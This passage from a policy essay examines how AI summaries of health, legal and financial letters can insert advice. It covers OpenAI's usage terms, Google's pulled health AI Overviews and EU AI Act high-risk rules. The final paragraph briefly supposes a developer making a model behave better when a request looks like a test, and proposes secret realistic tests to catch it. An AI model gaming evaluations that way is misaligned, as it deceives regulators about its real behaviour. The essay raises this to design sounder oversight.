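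OpenAI thus distinguishes between helping people understand information and giving them tailored advice. In the pension conversation, the first reply helps the reader understand the letter, and the third is the first to tailor advice, by taking the heart condition into account. The phrase "a steep price" comes between these two replies. It is based only on the letter, but it could influence the decision as much as the tailored replies.

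The restriction also applies to what people do with the product. If ChatGPT answers "So what should I do?" with tailored legal advice, the person who asked may be the one breaking the policy. The law firm Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* tells businesses that the tools will work as before and users can still ask for legal, medical and financial advice. It describes the revisions as essentially an attempt to limit liability for what the tools produce.

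Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes disclaimers about legal advice as one way OpenAI, Google and Anthropic protect themselves from claims. It quotes Brenda Leong, director of the AI division at the law firm ZwillGen, who thinks people have some responsibility to understand that a machine is not their lawyer, doctor or financial adviser.

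A general warning to be careful with advice seems fair for someone who asks a chatbot whether to sue. It is less fair for someone who asks for a summary of a lease and gets a judgement about its terms, worded as if it came from the lease. As far as they know, they haven't relied on a machine for legal advice, and the warning can't identify which sentence is advice.

### Normal ranges in search results

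Search engines raise the same problem, though their users may never have chosen to use an AI system. In January 2026, *The Guardian* reported that Google had removed its AI Overviews for two searches, one for the normal range for "liver blood tests" and one for "liver function tests". Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* recounts that the newspaper had earlier found some of the feature's health information misleading. The complaint was that the ranges ignored factors such as the patient's age, sex and ethnicity.

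Many people who search for the normal range of a liver test presumably have a result in front of them. They compare it with the range and conclude that they are well or ill, even though the range contains no verdict or instruction and isn't about anyone in particular. If the answer omits that the range is wrong for someone of their age or sex, they have in effect received a false diagnosis.

Google's removal of AI overviews for particular searches shows how hard it is to control a general-purpose system one use at a time. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reports that slightly reworded versions of the same searches could still produce an overview, so removing it for one wording protects only the people who type that wording. Google told the newspaper that it doesn't comment on individual removals but takes action when overviews lack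 context or fall short of its policies.

Google also relies on warnings. It has said that its overviews will tell people when it is important to seek expert advice or check the information. But Gregory reported in the *Guardian* article *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that the company was downplaying its warnings that the medical advice might be wrong. *Curbside Chatbots* only counts disclaimers, so it can't show whether readers see them.

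### Summaries for officials under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, including making them accurate and allowing for human oversight. The Act is separate from the device law that governs scribes, but it also starts from a system's intended purpose, as stated in the provider's instructions, sales material, other statements and technical documents.

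A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product that needs outside certification, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose appears in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas that include public benefits, asylum and the courts. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the duties for Annex III uses will apply from 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products from 2 August 2028. Both dates are later than legislators first planned.

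The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, would treat high-risk uses as part of a general-purpose system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it. The guidelines won't bind the courts even when final. The consultation closed on 23 July, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* says there is no formal timetable for doing so.

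An Annex III system is exempt from the high-risk category under Article 6(3) if it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The provider must show that the system does one of four things: performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has finished, detects patterns in past decisions, or performs a task that is only preparatory to an assessment. Systems that profile people can never qualify. The provider decides for itself whether a system qualifies, but the Commission wants the conditions read narrowly. The exemption doesn't cover regulated products, so the provider of an AI scribe that needs outside certification as a medical device can't avoid the high-risk duties by calling the scribe's notes preparatory.

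Whether a summary for an official qualifies depends on what else it does. The European Commission gives these examples:

| Reader | What the system does | Draft verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits official | Summarises medical reports, and the official must review the relevant information in them | Exempt |
| Benefits official | Summarises an interview that the official attended and can check | Exempt |
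| Asylum official | Produces neutral summaries of interviews, without suggesting next steps or outcomes | Exempt |
| Asylum official | Adds things the applicant didn't say, judges credibility or links statements to the law | Not exempt |
| Judge | Identifies the relevant legal aspects of sources and summarises them | Probably high-risk |
| The public | Puts a court's judgment into plain language for a press release | Outside the category |

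A system that makes a specific recommendation on a case is not doing preparatory work. The asylum examples go further and nearly rule out inserted judgements. An inference the system adds would be something the applicant didn't say, and a remark that an account "seems inconsistent" would be a judgement of credibility.

Omission is harder to fit into the draft guidelines. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management*, a page of examples, lists as acceptable a system that creates "neutral, non-prioritised summaries" of interviews. It is hard to see how a summary could be non-prioritised, since a summariser has to decide what matters. Under the draft guidelines, a system that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" also doesn't qualify for the exemption for narrow procedural tasks, because this is a value judgement. Dropping a paragraph from a summary of a medical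 report involves much the same judgement, but the official sees no label.

In the first example, the safeguard is the official reading the relevant parts of the reports. If the official uses the summary to decide which parts are relevant, reading them won't reveal what the summary left out. The second example is safer because the official heard the interview and may remember what is missing. The Commission warns that a provider can't avoid the high-risk category simply by requiring human involvement, yet its verdict on the medical reports seems to depend heavily on such a requirement.

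It is also unclear how many insertions a system may make before it loses the exemption. The examples describe what a provider intends a system to do, but a system that "goes beyond these functions" is no longer exempt. If one invented detail were enough to lose the exemption, probably no language model could qualify, since even the best model in Ding and colleagues' tests wrote some unfaithful sentences. If only deliberate additions count, the rule has the same gap as the MHRA's treatment of unintended outputs.

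A general-purpose chatbot may have more trouble qualifying for the exemption than a plain summariser. The Commission says that low-risk modules inside a single assistant can't use the exemption if the assistant steers the analysis of whether someone is eligible. Two products could therefore give an asylum official the same neutral summary, but only the one that wouldn't also answer "Should I approve this?" would be exempt. That makes sense, because the official can easily ask that question after reading the summary.

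These rules offer little protection to the person with the pension letter. Annex III covers officials deciding on other people's benefits, but it doesn't appear to cover a private person deciding when to take a pension. The Commission likewise excludes systems that parties to a court case or their lawyers use. A judge's summary may therefore be subject to strict rules that don't apply to the claimant's summary of the same documents.

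### Judging by function or by claim

One response to these difficulties is to judge a general-purpose system by what it foreseeably does. Its maker knows that people will ask about blood tests and leases, since news reports show this even if its own records do not. The terms of service do not change the effect on a reader. On Baker Donelson's reading, OpenAI's policy update changed the wording but not the product, so a regulator who looked at function would have seen no reason to treat ChatGPT differently the next day.

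Taken literally, however, this approach covers far too much, because people will foreseeably use a chatbot for almost anything they can put into words. Its maker would count as a device manufacturer, an investment adviser and a law firm, and would probably respond by making the chatbot refuse to discuss such letters at all. People who can't afford a professional, or can't follow the letter without help, would lose the most. Weissman and colleagues' results also show that device-like output can be good advice.

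Companies could evade a test of function too. If regulators counted explicit recommendations, a company could train its model to avoid "should" but still let it use phrases that imply a judgement, such as "a steep price". Companies could also split a product into parts that each look harmless, though the Commission tries to prevent this by assessing connected parts together.

Judging a product by its maker's claims gives the company the same certainty as in device law, and doesn't make it responsible for every use people find for the product. Nobody expects the maker of a meat thermometer to prove that the thermometer can detect a fever. A clear statement of what a product is for also gives users who read it some warning about other uses.

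The comparison with the thermometer fails because a thermometer's maker doesn't advertise it as useful for any question a person might have. A company with a general-purpose product can attract customers with a broad promise and then disclaim the uses that carry legal duties. Under the Commission's draft, the product's whole presentation counts, which closes the crudest version of this loophole. But a company that repeated its exclusions in every document and promoted none of the excluded uses might still avoid those duties while its chatbot answered the same questions as before.

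The same draft shows that a claims test can also cover too much. A company that honestly calls its chatbot broadly useful could be treated as having claimed every high-risk use it didn't exclude, including ones it never thought about. A company that made no specific claim would then be worse off than one that made a narrow claim.

For systems with no single use, Weissman and colleagues suggest that regulators could instead authorise "generalized" decision support, or assess the company rather than each product. Either approach would avoid the impractical task of listing uses in advance. But they concede that nobody knows how best to show that such a broad product is safe and effective, and that approving a company gives uncertain guarantees about what its product achieves.

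For inserted judgements, a narrower rule looks more workable. A maker's duties could depend at first on what it claims its product does, but tests of the product's behaviour could override those claims. A regulator would give the system ordinary letters about health, money and law, ask only for summaries, and count the verdicts and recommendations in the summaries that weren't in the letters. If the count exceeded a published limit, the maker could no longer rely on calling its product a summariser. The maker wouldn't be penalised just because a user eventually asked for advice, and it couldn't pass the test by rewriting its terms.

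A developer could still cheat, for instance by making the model behave better when a request looks like a test, so the regulator would need to use realistic letters and keep them secret. Omissions would need a separate check, since the liver-test overviews misled people without giving any verdict or recommendation that could be counted. It would also be hard to choose a sensible limit before measuring how often current systems insert advice into a plain summary.
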